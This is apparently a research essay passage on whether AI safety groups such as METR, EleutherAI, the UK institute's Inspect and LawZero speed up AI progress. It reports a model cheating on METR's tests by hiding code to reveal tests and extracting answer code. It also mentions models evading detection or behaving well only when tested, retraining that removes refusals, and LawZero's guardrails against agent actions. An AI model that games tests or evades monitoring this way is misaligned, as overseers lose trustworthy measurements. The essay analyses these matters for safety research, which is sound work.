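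He accepted that the same information would attract investment and might help researchers to make progress. He expected the harm from this to be much smaller than the benefits, because people who build language models already have a good sense of their abilities, whereas officials and the public do not. Those most eager for faster progress were also running short of chips and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would have less and less effect. He also expected a speed-up now to slow progress later, as discussed in the previous section. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

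That leaves a wide margin for error. At a ratio of five, the benefits of publishing could be 80% smaller than he expected and still equal the harms. But errors in the two estimates multiply. If the benefits are half as large and the harms three times as large as he expected, the ratio falls to about 0.8, and publishing does slightly more harm than good.

I think the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that it is safe to inform outsiders. Investors are outsiders too, and they supply the money. METR's chart may persuade a fund manager even if it teaches an engineer at OpenAI nothing. Christiano would presumably reply that extra money can't buy much when chips and people are scarce. Yet the four largest builders of data centres now expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, so shortages have not prevented a huge expansion, even if they have made it more expensive.

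Christiano also denied that secrecy was a safe default, because keeping the public ignorant could itself lead to a catastrophe. He believed that most researchers who thought about AI safety supported sharing, and said he would become more doubtful if a relevant community turned out to oppose it. This only partly answers the worry that the most optimistic group will always publish first, since he was relying on his impression of people's views, not a survey.

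### Useful agents and reward hacking

Christiano was less worried about speeding up agents than about speeding up AI in general. An early agent such as AutoGPT, popular in 2023, prompted a language model for one step at a time, and a person would probably consider each step sensible. He thought people could follow and correct such a system more easily than one large model trained from start to finish on a measurable goal. He also suggested that agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success, instead of doing what they wanted.

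The laboratories then used reinforcement learning to train models on coding and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. This training rewards a model for satisfying the checker by any means available. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

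Because of this cheating, METR did not consider its time horizon estimate reliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts. METR also cautioned that a test's instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may not be the same in ordinary use. In November the blogger thezvi warned users about the same problem, known as reward hacking, in OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

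Christiano's prediction has proved wrong for the agents that laboratories sell. Serious cheating appeared while OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. The prediction might have held if laboratories had kept building agents from simple steps that people could inspect, but commercial pressure favoured whatever worked best.

This removes one of his reasons to be relaxed about accelerating agents, but the main case for publishing still holds, since customers and officials would want to know about the cheating too. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was so easy to see, because more serious problems would probably be visible too. If future models cheated much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

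### Investors and the self-fulfilling trend

In July 2026 a researcher who had written one of METR's test tasks argued that METR's famous chart probably increases the danger from AI. The researcher's main evidence was a January essay by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm. They called the performance of agents on long tasks the one exponential curve to bet on. They cited METR's seven-month doubling time and expected agents to reliably handle a day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037.

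The critic complained that companies, investors and suppliers can do more with information about capability trends than the public can. Ordinary people can try the latest models themselves, and they can't do much about a trend line. The critic conceded that governments seem to learn from METR's chart, and still considered most of METR's other work very helpful. For example, tests of how easily people can monitor a model give developers a reason to make their models easier to monitor, whereas a test of general ability gives them a reason to make their models more capable.

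The critic also compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of components on a chip doubled at a steady rate. Moore said in 2000 that the law had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip companies accepted the rate as normal and invested enough to match it, because they expected to fall behind if they didn't. On this view, METR helps cause the growth it reports.

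METR's chart could have contributed only to capability growth after March 2025, when METR published it. The trend it shows begins in 2019, and the original paper already mentioned a possible acceleration since 2024, so the chart can't explain either. Most of the growth since publication continues the earlier pattern.

The chart's effect on investment is harder to rule out. Suppose the chart is responsible for 1% of this year's spending on data centres, or about $7 billion. That would bring AGI forward by a few days at most on the assumptions Christiano used in the dispute over RLHF, and by two or three weeks at most on Habryka's. The 1% is my illustration, since nobody has measured the chart's influence on investors. It may well be too high, because Sequoia had many other reasons to invest in AI, including the companies' revenue.

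### What harm would look like

A METR staff member, speaking personally, answered a similar worry in a separate online discussion. The staff member argued that the laboratories already believe AI could soon speed up its own development and are openly working towards it. The public does not believe it yet, so publishing the trend mostly informs the public of what the laboratories already think. METR then tries to increase the benefit by briefing policymakers and helping companies write safety policies.

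The reply also described what the world would look like if the main effect were to speed up such work:

- Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents.
- Businesses would choose between AI products on the basis of time horizons.
- Laboratories would have plans, public or leaked, to reach a particular horizon by a particular date, such as 16 hours by the second quarter of a year.

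No request of the first kind is publicly known, though only METR and the companies would be in a position to know about one.

There is also no good evidence that time horizons decide sales. In the same discussion, someone who works at a frontier laboratory said that ordinary users don't know or care about benchmark results when they choose a provider. Large corporate customers may be different. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes, as one reaction to the chart, chief executives who have radically changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. If that is right, the chart increases demand for AI generally without helping one company win a contract from another, and the staff member's test would miss this effect.

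The evidence for the third sign, the one closest to Moore's law, is mixed. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another’s time-horizon scores", and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of keeping the curve rising. This does not show that the companies plan their research around METR's measure. The laboratory employee said that his or her company cares about long tasks and automating AI research for reasons that have nothing to do with METR's benchmark. OpenAI now reports its agents' success by task length, in hours of human work, but sets no target for these figures. It does aim to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That goal concerns the capability that worries METR, but OpenAI did not express it as a time horizon.

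METR's staff member thought that a horizon was also less useful for planning than Moore's law. A chip company that expected smaller components in two years could order equipment and design products for them, while a laboratory that wants to double its horizon still has to discover how to do it. This seems right for research, but a fund can use the trend to decide how much to spend on data centres without knowing which method will produce the next improvement. None of the three signs would reveal that kind of harm, so their absence is better evidence about the laboratories' research plans than about their funding.

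The benefits are just as hard to trace. Witkin quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. OpenAI says the law should require laboratories to track and report signs that AI is accelerating AI research, and it welcomes the fact that several organisations have begun to publish such measurements. This suggests that measurement can spread, but it does not show that METR's chart has led to a law or safety measure that would not otherwise exist. Christiano's ratio of five to ten depends on the chart having had such an effect.

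### Attempts to limit the hype

METR made several choices partly to discourage a contest between laboratories. It does not publish a ranked leaderboard, and its original chart did not colour the models by company. It discussed the risks in several sections of the original paper and has since added warnings and follow-up studies. It also keeps many of its tasks private, though mainly to stop models from learning the answers in training. The staff member mentioned stronger measures, such as publishing less often, seeking less publicity or deliberately making a worse benchmark, but found none of them attractive for now.

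METR's policy is to publish any estimate it can stand behind once the model is public, but it does not promise to test every model. In 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without an estimate. Although METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity, not caution, they make its chart a poor basis for companies to compete for sales.

Keeping the tasks private gives only partial protection. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set had just 14 tasks one to four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell. METR had published descriptions of the topics, so a laboratory could pay for training examples on similar problems and raise its score by solving one or two more tasks. It might also do this by accident, because many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises of the kind laboratories train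 on anyway. The post also suggests that METR's choice of curve made exponential growth almost inevitable. A METR researcher replied that other curves produced the same trend, and another commenter found a similar result without assuming a particular curve. The small number of tasks is the more serious problem, and METR has since added longer ones.

The warnings have had little visible effect on how people use the chart. Lee notes that a reader has to hover over the point for Claude Opus 4.6 to see its enormous confidence interval, while the steep line is obvious. Rein wrote on social media that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", and the discussion about acceleration continued. Sequoia extrapolated the trend more than a decade ahead. METR could put the confidence interval in the headline and the real-work results next to the chart. It would lose some publicity,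 but officials and investors would get a more accurate picture, which is the main benefit Christiano argues for.

### FrontierMath and the laboratory that paid for it

METR's chart gives every laboratory the same information, but a measurement can also favour one of them. An example is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Epoch released it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for the work. At the time, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%, and at about the same time Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

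Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the work. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director and later a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back to check results independently. OpenAI agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

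Even if OpenAI kept to this agreement, its access to the problems was valuable. A laboratory with hundreds of hard, unpublished problems can try two training methods and see which produces a model that is better at mathematics. Its rivals can't run the same comparison without asking Epoch. Holding some problems back protects the published score from cheating, but the laboratory can still use the others to guide its research. The secrecy also kept contributors from choosing whether to help a frontier laboratory, and some safety-minded mathematicians might have refused.

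Scores then rose quickly. The first results overstated the pace somewhat, since Epoch found in April 2025 that the public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested a different version, probably with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed. Epoch added a harder tier that July, and the best model scored about 5% on it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly 98% of a corrected version of that tier. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much its access contributed. Models improved at mathematics generally over the same period, so the access was probably a small part of the cause, but unlike METR's chart, it helped a laboratory directly.

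METR takes no cash from the laboratories, which avoids the most obvious part of this problem. But it still depends on them for access to unreleased models, and they can attach conditions. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Unlike Epoch in 2024, METR disclosed these arrangements at the top of each publication.

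## EleutherAI, Inspect and shared tools for safety research

METR depends on the laboratories for access to unreleased models. In 2020, outside researchers could rarely study the inner workings of released models either. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an online service, so users could send it text and read the replies but could not examine its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to build a public copy of GPT-3. It is now a non-profit research institute with 15 full- and part-time staff.

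### How volunteers built open models

OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data, so the volunteers assembled their own dataset, the Pile, which holds more than 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions, computer code and Wikipedia. According to EleutherAI's history of its first year, the group started with free access to Google's AI chips through a research programme. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, then offered its own chips for free if EleutherAI published the finished weights. The announcement to members mentioned that CoreWeave was excited about breaking Microsoft's monopoly, so commercial rivalry helped fund the project almost from the start.

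| Release | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Early 2022 | 20 billion |
| Pythia | April 2023 | 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion |

*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were each the largest public English-language model of its type when released. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, is still about nine times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. The volunteers thought of GPT-Neo as a trial run. They left the finished models on their hard drives for months and were surprised by the interest when they released them.

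### The 2021 case for release

EleutherAI's members took the dangers of AI seriously, and people often asked them why they were giving away a large model. In a 2021 essay, *Why release a large language model?*, EleutherAI argued that the first very powerful AI might be little more than a larger version of existing language models, so researchers should study these models before they become dangerous. Research on a model's inner workings requires its weights, and some abilities appear only in larger models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous".

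EleutherAI also thought that secrecy had already failed. In its view, more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed that enlarging a simple, known design worked. The essay listed six other large models from companies and institutes in the United States, China and South Korea. But EleutherAI said it would not release a truly unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, which would be more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3.

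The essay's claims about cost are hard to reconcile. Safety researchers don't need EleutherAI to copy GPT-3 for them if anyone can do it, but if only rich organisations can, a free copy helps poor spammers and fraudsters as well as poor researchers. EleutherAI answered that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably cause more than 99% of the harm, and that they could obtain the technology anyway, but the essay offers no data for this.

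It also deals more with misuse than with helping the laboratories move faster. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, told VentureBeat that models like GPT-3 would become a commodity whether or not EleutherAI released one. This is the usual "others would do it anyway" defence, and as with RLHF, if it holds, the release did less good as well as less harm. EleutherAI also did not regard all faster progress as harmful. In a statement to the US Senate, its executive director, Stella Biderman, wrote that the group's founders felt that withholding GPT-3 had stifled innovation as well as research on the model's limits and biases.

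EleutherAI's GPT-Neo gave researchers about nine months' head start on open English-language models larger than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists only five families of public models of this type larger than GPT-2. Two were EleutherAI's own, and a third did not work with its published code. The others were a Chinese model and a set from Meta with up to 13 billion parameters, which came out around the end of 2021. The model GPT-NeoX-20B had a shorter lead, since Meta released its larger OPT models in May 2022. But Meta trained OPT partly on EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile, so OPT might have come later, or been worse, without EleutherAI.

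### What Pythia lets a researcher do

Weights alone can't show when a model developed a harmful behaviour or which training text caused it. EleutherAI built Pythia to answer questions of this kind. It trained models of eight sizes, each once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). EleutherAI trained every model in each set on the same text in the same order. It saved each model at 154 points in training, making 2,464 versions in all, and published a tool that reconstructs the text used at each step. OPT, by comparison, offered two saved versions of some of its models, and BLOOM, another large open model of 2022, offered eight.

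One of the paper's experiments shows why this matters. It tested whether the pronouns in training text make a model more biased about gender. The team took a saved version of a model that had completed 79% of its training and edited the remaining text so that most of the pronouns were feminine instead of masculine. They then finished the training and compared the result with the original model on a test of gender bias. The two models had read the same documents in the same order, so the edited pronouns were the only planned difference between them. The team also tried editing only the last 7% of the text. The edits reduced the measured bias. A researcher with only the finished weights would have had to train a model from the beginning, which takes about five times as much computation as repeating the last 21%.

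Other results depended on having models of several sizes. About 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms appeared often in the training data. Smaller models largely did not show this pattern. The team also found that a passage's position in the training data did not affect whether the model memorised it, so a company can't protect private information by putting it at the start of training.

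Pythia offered companies much less. Its models performed about as well as OPT models of the same size, which were already public. The paper did report that models with under a billion parameters could process four to eight times as much text per training step as was standard, which shortens training for any developer with enough chips. But frontier models were already hundreds of times larger than that.

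### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Anyone who can study a model's weights can also retrain them. A company may train its model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but a user who downloads the weights can usually undo this with a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would resist such tampering better if it had never been trained on the dangerous material. The team, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, used the design of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model.

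The filter works in two stages. First, a text search checked every training document for key terms, which a language model had collected from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. About 92% of the training documents passed. The rest went to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Because the classifier read so few documents, it used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the search flagged.

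The team trained each model on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then tested it on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and created a second test that never shows the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and the team saw no loss of unrelated knowledge.

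To simulate an attack, the team trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, over about 10,000 steps. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles how a finished model processes harmful topics. It soon stopped working even when the extra training used harmless Wikipedia articles, whereas filtering was unaffected.

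A determined attacker could still do much more than this attack, which used about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took around 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a lack of computing power would not stop anyone who got that far. They think a lack of good training material might, because the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, but they don't know how much material a real attacker would need.

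Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. In an open-book test with 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when the team supplied a scientific abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. The team points out that a person who can find the right document may not need the model's help. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text does not reliably make models less toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which few documents contain, but not for general behaviour. They also tried teaching the model false biology, but this often increased its test scores.

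The project probably did almost nothing to speed up AI. It removes knowledge rather than adding it, and the published models are weaker than other open models of the same size. In Christiano's formula for spillovers, its B would be close to zero.

### Inspect and the parts of a test

The UK AI Security Institute also makes Inspect, free software for testing models, which it released in May 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide explains how researchers build a test from a few standard parts:

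- The dataset is a list of questions or tasks, each with a correct answer or marking instructions.
- The solver is the procedure for attempting a task. It may simply ask the model a question, or it may let the model reason step by step, criticise its own answer or use tools.
- The scorer marks the result by comparing text, running a check or asking another model to judge.
- For tasks that involve running code, a sandbox keeps the model's commands away from the tester's own computer.

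In one example from the UK AI Security Institute, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The solver lets the model run commands, keep a to-do list and make three attempts. The sandbox contains the practice system, and the scorer checks whether the answer includes the flag. A researcher can run the same test on another company's model by changing one setting.

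Safety groups have adopted Inspect widely. Apollo Research had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own software, but it switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating other people's work (*Apollo is adopting Inspect*). The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* quotes a METR engineer who calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. The playbook announcement also reports more than 240 contributors to the software and a companion collection of over 200 ready-made tests. That collection began in 2024 with help from the institute and two other organisations. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* shows that a London non-profit now maintains it.

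It is less clear how much the laboratories use Inspect. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, mentions governments, companies and academics as users, but the institute's announcements name no frontier laboratory and give no figures for use by companies. Inspect can test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but outsiders can run those tests, so this doesn't show that the companies use it themselves. The institute tests unreleased models for several laboratories, so its software contributes to some releases even if the laboratories' own engineers never run it.

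Without Inspect, Apollo would have kept its old software, so the main benefit is the engineering time each group saves. If ten safety groups each saved six months of an engineer's time, they would save five years in total, which is useful in a field with about 600 technical staff. A laboratory might save the same six months, but that would be a far smaller share of its engineering time.

### When a test becomes training

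A test has the same parts as a training environment, which is a set of tasks on which a model practises. In the flag example, a developer could let a model attempt the task thousands of times, reward it whenever the scorer found the flag, and adjust its weights to make successful attempts more likely. The laboratories already train agents this way on coding and mathematics problems.

Companies already sell or publish software for both evaluating and training models. Prime Intellect, which makes training tools, describes a single framework for defining and scoring tasks in both evaluation and reinforcement learning. A guide hosted by Mintlify divides the framework's environments into a dataset, a set of tools with a sandbox, and a scoring rule, which is close to Inspect's design. Scale AI, which supplies data to leading developers, offers simulated workplaces for training and testing agents,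 and reports that nearly half of its new training-data projects involve reinforcement learning environments.

Some spillover is therefore possible, but Inspect's share of it is probably small. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. Two hundred free tests would add little to a collection on that scale. Many of them are also standard benchmarks that the laboratories already run, and the UK AI Security Institute deliberately included most of those that frontier developers report. Training on these benchmarks would raise a company's scores but make them a poor measure of its models' abilities.

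Developers who want to measure progress between training runs have more to gain from Inspect. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes how a developer can train a model with OpenEnv, then use Inspect to test it on tasks it has not seen. Like EleutherAI's testing software, Inspect is useful to both safety researchers and laboratory engineers, and its makers can't offer it to only one group. They have more control over which tests they publish. A set of difficult programming tasks with automatic scoring is more useful for training than a test of whether a model deceives its users, though a laboratory could also train on the deception test and teach its model to behave well only when it is being tested.

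### What the companies took

The clearest evidence that an outside group's tools helped companies comes from EleutherAI's early work. According to Biderman and colleagues, developers used the Pile for Meta's OPT, for a model with 530 billion parameters from Microsoft and Nvidia, and for China's WuDao. The Israeli company AI21 Labs also used it for its commercial model Jurassic-1, but did not state this outright in its paper. EleutherAI found out by getting the model to repeat parts of its training data, and the developers later confirmed it privately.

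GPT-J's developers also made training more efficient by running two calculations side by side in each layer of the model. Language models normally run these in sequence, one relating words to each other and the other processing each word separately. Black and colleagues report that the change increased training speed by 15%, because it reduced the traffic between chips. Google used the same technique in PaLM, its leading language model of 2022. This is a clear case of a frontier laboratory adopting a method from a group that cared about safety, though nobody knows how soon Google would have found the method itself.

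Most of EleutherAI's other technical gains helped it catch up with other labs. InfoQ (2021) reports that GPT-J was 125% more efficient to train than GPT-Neo, but GPT-Neo ran on awkward software that its own developers constantly complained about. OpenAI had already trained a model 29 times the size of GPT-J.

EleutherAI's habit of working in public creates a risk that is harder to trace. Phang and colleagues admit that better-funded industry laboratories can take ideas from its open discussions and carry them out first. They thought the benefits of openness justified this risk, but they were mainly worried about losing credit. They also acknowledged that the group could review its major releases for possible harm but not every conversation. By October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, EleutherAI had set up a team called CarperAI to work openly on RLHF. This weakens Habryka's claim that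 hardly anyone else was pursuing the method, although it is again unclear whether the team counts as "others", given EleutherAI's interest in safety.

None of this shows that EleutherAI moved the date of powerful AI by more than a few days. Microsoft and Google could have collected their own text, and OpenAI already had. Smaller companies probably gained more from the Pile, because collecting and cleaning data took a larger share of their resources. Those companies had less effect on the pace at the frontier, except by adding to the competition.

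### What a non-profit still adds

EleutherAI reports over 100 million downloads of its models and more than 200 research papers. The download figure shows that people use the models, but not who they are or why. One automated system may download the same model thousands of times, and no one has published a breakdown of downloads between safety research and commercial products.

Another open general-purpose model from a non-profit would now give safety researchers little they don't already have, and give companies even less. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and in 2026 companies still release strong open-weight models within months of the frontier, which safety researchers can download and examine. EleutherAI seems to have reached the same conclusion, since none of the models it trained for Pythia or *Deep Ignorance* was as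 large as GPT-NeoX-20B.

Companies seldom publish the training data, its order and the saved versions that made the Pythia experiments possible. EleutherAI does, and the Allen Institute for AI, another non-profit, has published similar material with its OLMo models since 2024. If EleutherAI closed, some of this work would continue, but probably not the pairs of models with and without dangerous knowledge. Several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their training data by the time *Deep Ignorance* appeared, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Only the outside team behind *Deep Ignorance* published enough for others to test and copy the filtering.

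The short lag also makes this research more urgent. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to people with basic scientific training who wanted to make biological or similar weapons. If open-weight models follow 6 to 12 months behind, they would have reached that level between November 2025 and May 2026. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and filtering works only if a developer does it before training. EleutherAI now runs a programme with FAR.AI, another safety non-profit, on training open-weight models more safely. EleutherAI's own models are too weak to pose this danger, so filtering will reduce the risk only if the companies that release the strongest open-weight models use it.

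## LawZero and the attempt to build a safer kind of AI outside the laboratories

Filtering removes knowledge from a model but leaves the usual training methods in place. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, wants to replace those methods. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, launched it in June 2025. LawZero (2025) said that it was responding to evidence of deception and self-preservation in frontier models. Bengio blames the way laboratories train these models, first to imitate human writing and then, through rewards, to get results. His alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own.

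### Money, staff and results so far

LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) lists Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the donors. Bengio expected this to pay for about 18 months of basic research. A grant from the Gates Foundation then raised the total above $35 million, and by February 2026 LawZero had about 30 staff.

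*Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that LawZero hopes to become much larger, with more than 200 staff, and that the Canadian government has signed a letter of intent to support it. Press reports mentioned more than $100 million, but the letter itself did not provide any money. LawZero said it would spend most of its money on computing. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing parts of Scientist AI.

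LawZero's main results so far are a research plan and a mathematical argument. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the plan, without equations, a few months before LawZero's launch. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) then argued that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training would rarely produce a dangerous system. It lists requirements for preparing the training data but gives no finished method for doing so.

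Bengio has become more hopeful about solving the technical problem but more worried about the time left to do it. In January he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, he moved LawZero towards goals it could reach sooner. He says in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* that LawZero now wants to demonstrate a training method that does not almost always lead to reward hacking.

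### How Scientist AI would work

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system keeps several theories at once and gives each a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ simplicity × how well it predicts the data

A theory's starting weight halves with each extra bit of information (a single yes-or-no choice) needed to write it down. Suppose theory B takes three more bits than theory A, so it starts with an eighth of A's weight. If the data are 24 times as likely under B as under A, B ends with three times A's weight, which gives B 75% of the total and A 25%. If a drug has a 90% chance of working under B and 10% under A, the system's estimate is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%, or 70%. A system that used only the more likely theory would give an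 estimate of 90%.

Most training text records what people claimed, which may be false. LawZero would therefore rewrite a sentence such as "this drug is safe" as "this author wrote, on this date, that the drug is safe". The system has to explain why the author wrote it, perhaps because the drug is safe or because the author works for the manufacturer. Users can then ask how likely the drug is to be safe, instead of getting an imitation of what people write about it.

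In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that people can lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, keep no memory between questions, and act only by giving probabilities. They think it could speed up science by suggesting the experiments most likely to distinguish between rival theories, which people would then carry out. In TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio says people can have AI's benefits without building agents.

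### Blocking an agent's action

Laboratories are building agents anyway, so LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for them. Before an agent's action takes effect, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation of the rule. If the probability is above a set limit, the guardrail would block the action.

Suppose a company sets a limit of 1% for serious data loss, and its agent proposes deleting some old files to free up space.

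| Theory about the files | Probability that it is true | Chance of serious loss if the agent deletes them | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are spare copies | 97% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| They are the only customer records | 3% | 90% | 2.7% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.8% |

The guardrail blocks the deletion because 2.8% is above the limit, even though the files are very probably spare copies. If it used only the more likely theory, it would estimate the risk at 0.1% and let the agent continue.

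The estimates may be wrong, so the 2025 paper recommends a stricter limit when the system is unsure of them. The 2026 version also compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. For example, an emergency treatment might carry a 30% chance of serious harm when the patient faces a 60% chance without it. A fixed 1% limit would block advice to use the treatment, but the comparison would allow it.

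A limit on the risk of each action may still allow a lot of harm over a long task. If an agent takes 200 actions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of serious harm, every action passes a 1% limit, but the chance of at least one serious harm is 63%. To keep the risk for the whole task near 1%, the limit for each action would have to be about 0.005%. Such low estimates are hard to check, because testers would expect only one harmful outcome in 20,000 actions.

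### Does it need frontier-scale computing?

The 2025 paper says a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI agent it checks, or the agent may find a way round it. This makes computing power a serious problem for LawZero. On current spending forecasts, the four largest builders of data centres spend $35 million in about 25 minutes. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio plans to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or laboratories to train a version at the scale of frontier models.

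If LawZero trained that version itself, it would become a frontier developer. Anthropic's founders were worried about safety too, and their company now competes at the frontier. Laboratories could also use LawZero's methods to make more accurate models and then build agents from them, if LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) is right that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. And LawZero expects Scientist AI to speed up research in many fields.

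LawZero can begin without training anything near the frontier. Its short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing model, or train it further, so that it explains possible harms and estimates their probability. That should add little to frontier capabilities. But Bengio and colleagues think the danger comes from imitation and reward training, and an existing model has already had both. They expect much stronger safety guarantees only from a system trained from scratch. LawZero will therefore struggle to offer its strongest form of safety without frontier-scale training.

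The problem would remain if a government or laboratory paid for the large version, because the world would still gain another very capable system. It would be less serious if the computing came from what laboratories now use to train agents. Bengio wants to stop the advance towards ever more capable systems, and complains that most computing goes into training future models instead of using existing ones for society's benefit. LawZero is betting on differential technology development, which is much safer if its work replaces agent training than if it adds to it.

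Small experiments can only partly reduce the uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its answers should get closer to the single correct probability. A failure in a small version would therefore not refute the idea. Success would not prove it either, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable systems.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

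The 2025 paper acknowledges that users could turn Scientist AI into an agent. They could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, have ordinary software carry out that action, describe the result in the next question, and repeat. AutoGPT did something similar with language models in 2023. Scientist AI's lack of memory offers little protection, because the user's software can keep a record of earlier steps.

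LawZero would have another copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers and refuse any that are too risky. This could work while the developer controls access, but anyone who stole the model could run it without this check. LawZero accepts that laws and security are needed as well as technical measures.

LawZero is now working on agentic versions of Scientist AI, in which separate software would supply the goals and the guardrail would check the actions. Engineers could read the goals in that software, whereas they can't reliably find the goals of a model trained by reinforcement learning. That would be a real improvement, but the 2025 paper warns that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of reward training, since a plan that is good at achieving an innocent goal may use harmful means.

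A predictor could also influence the world without anyone turning it into an agent. Suppose people will withdraw their savings if the system gives a 90% chance of a run on their bank, but not if it gives 5%. Either forecast could prove accurate, so the system's choice between them would decide what happens. The 2025 paper suggests asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The 2026 paper proposes having separate software choose between such forecasts using explicit rules that people can audit.

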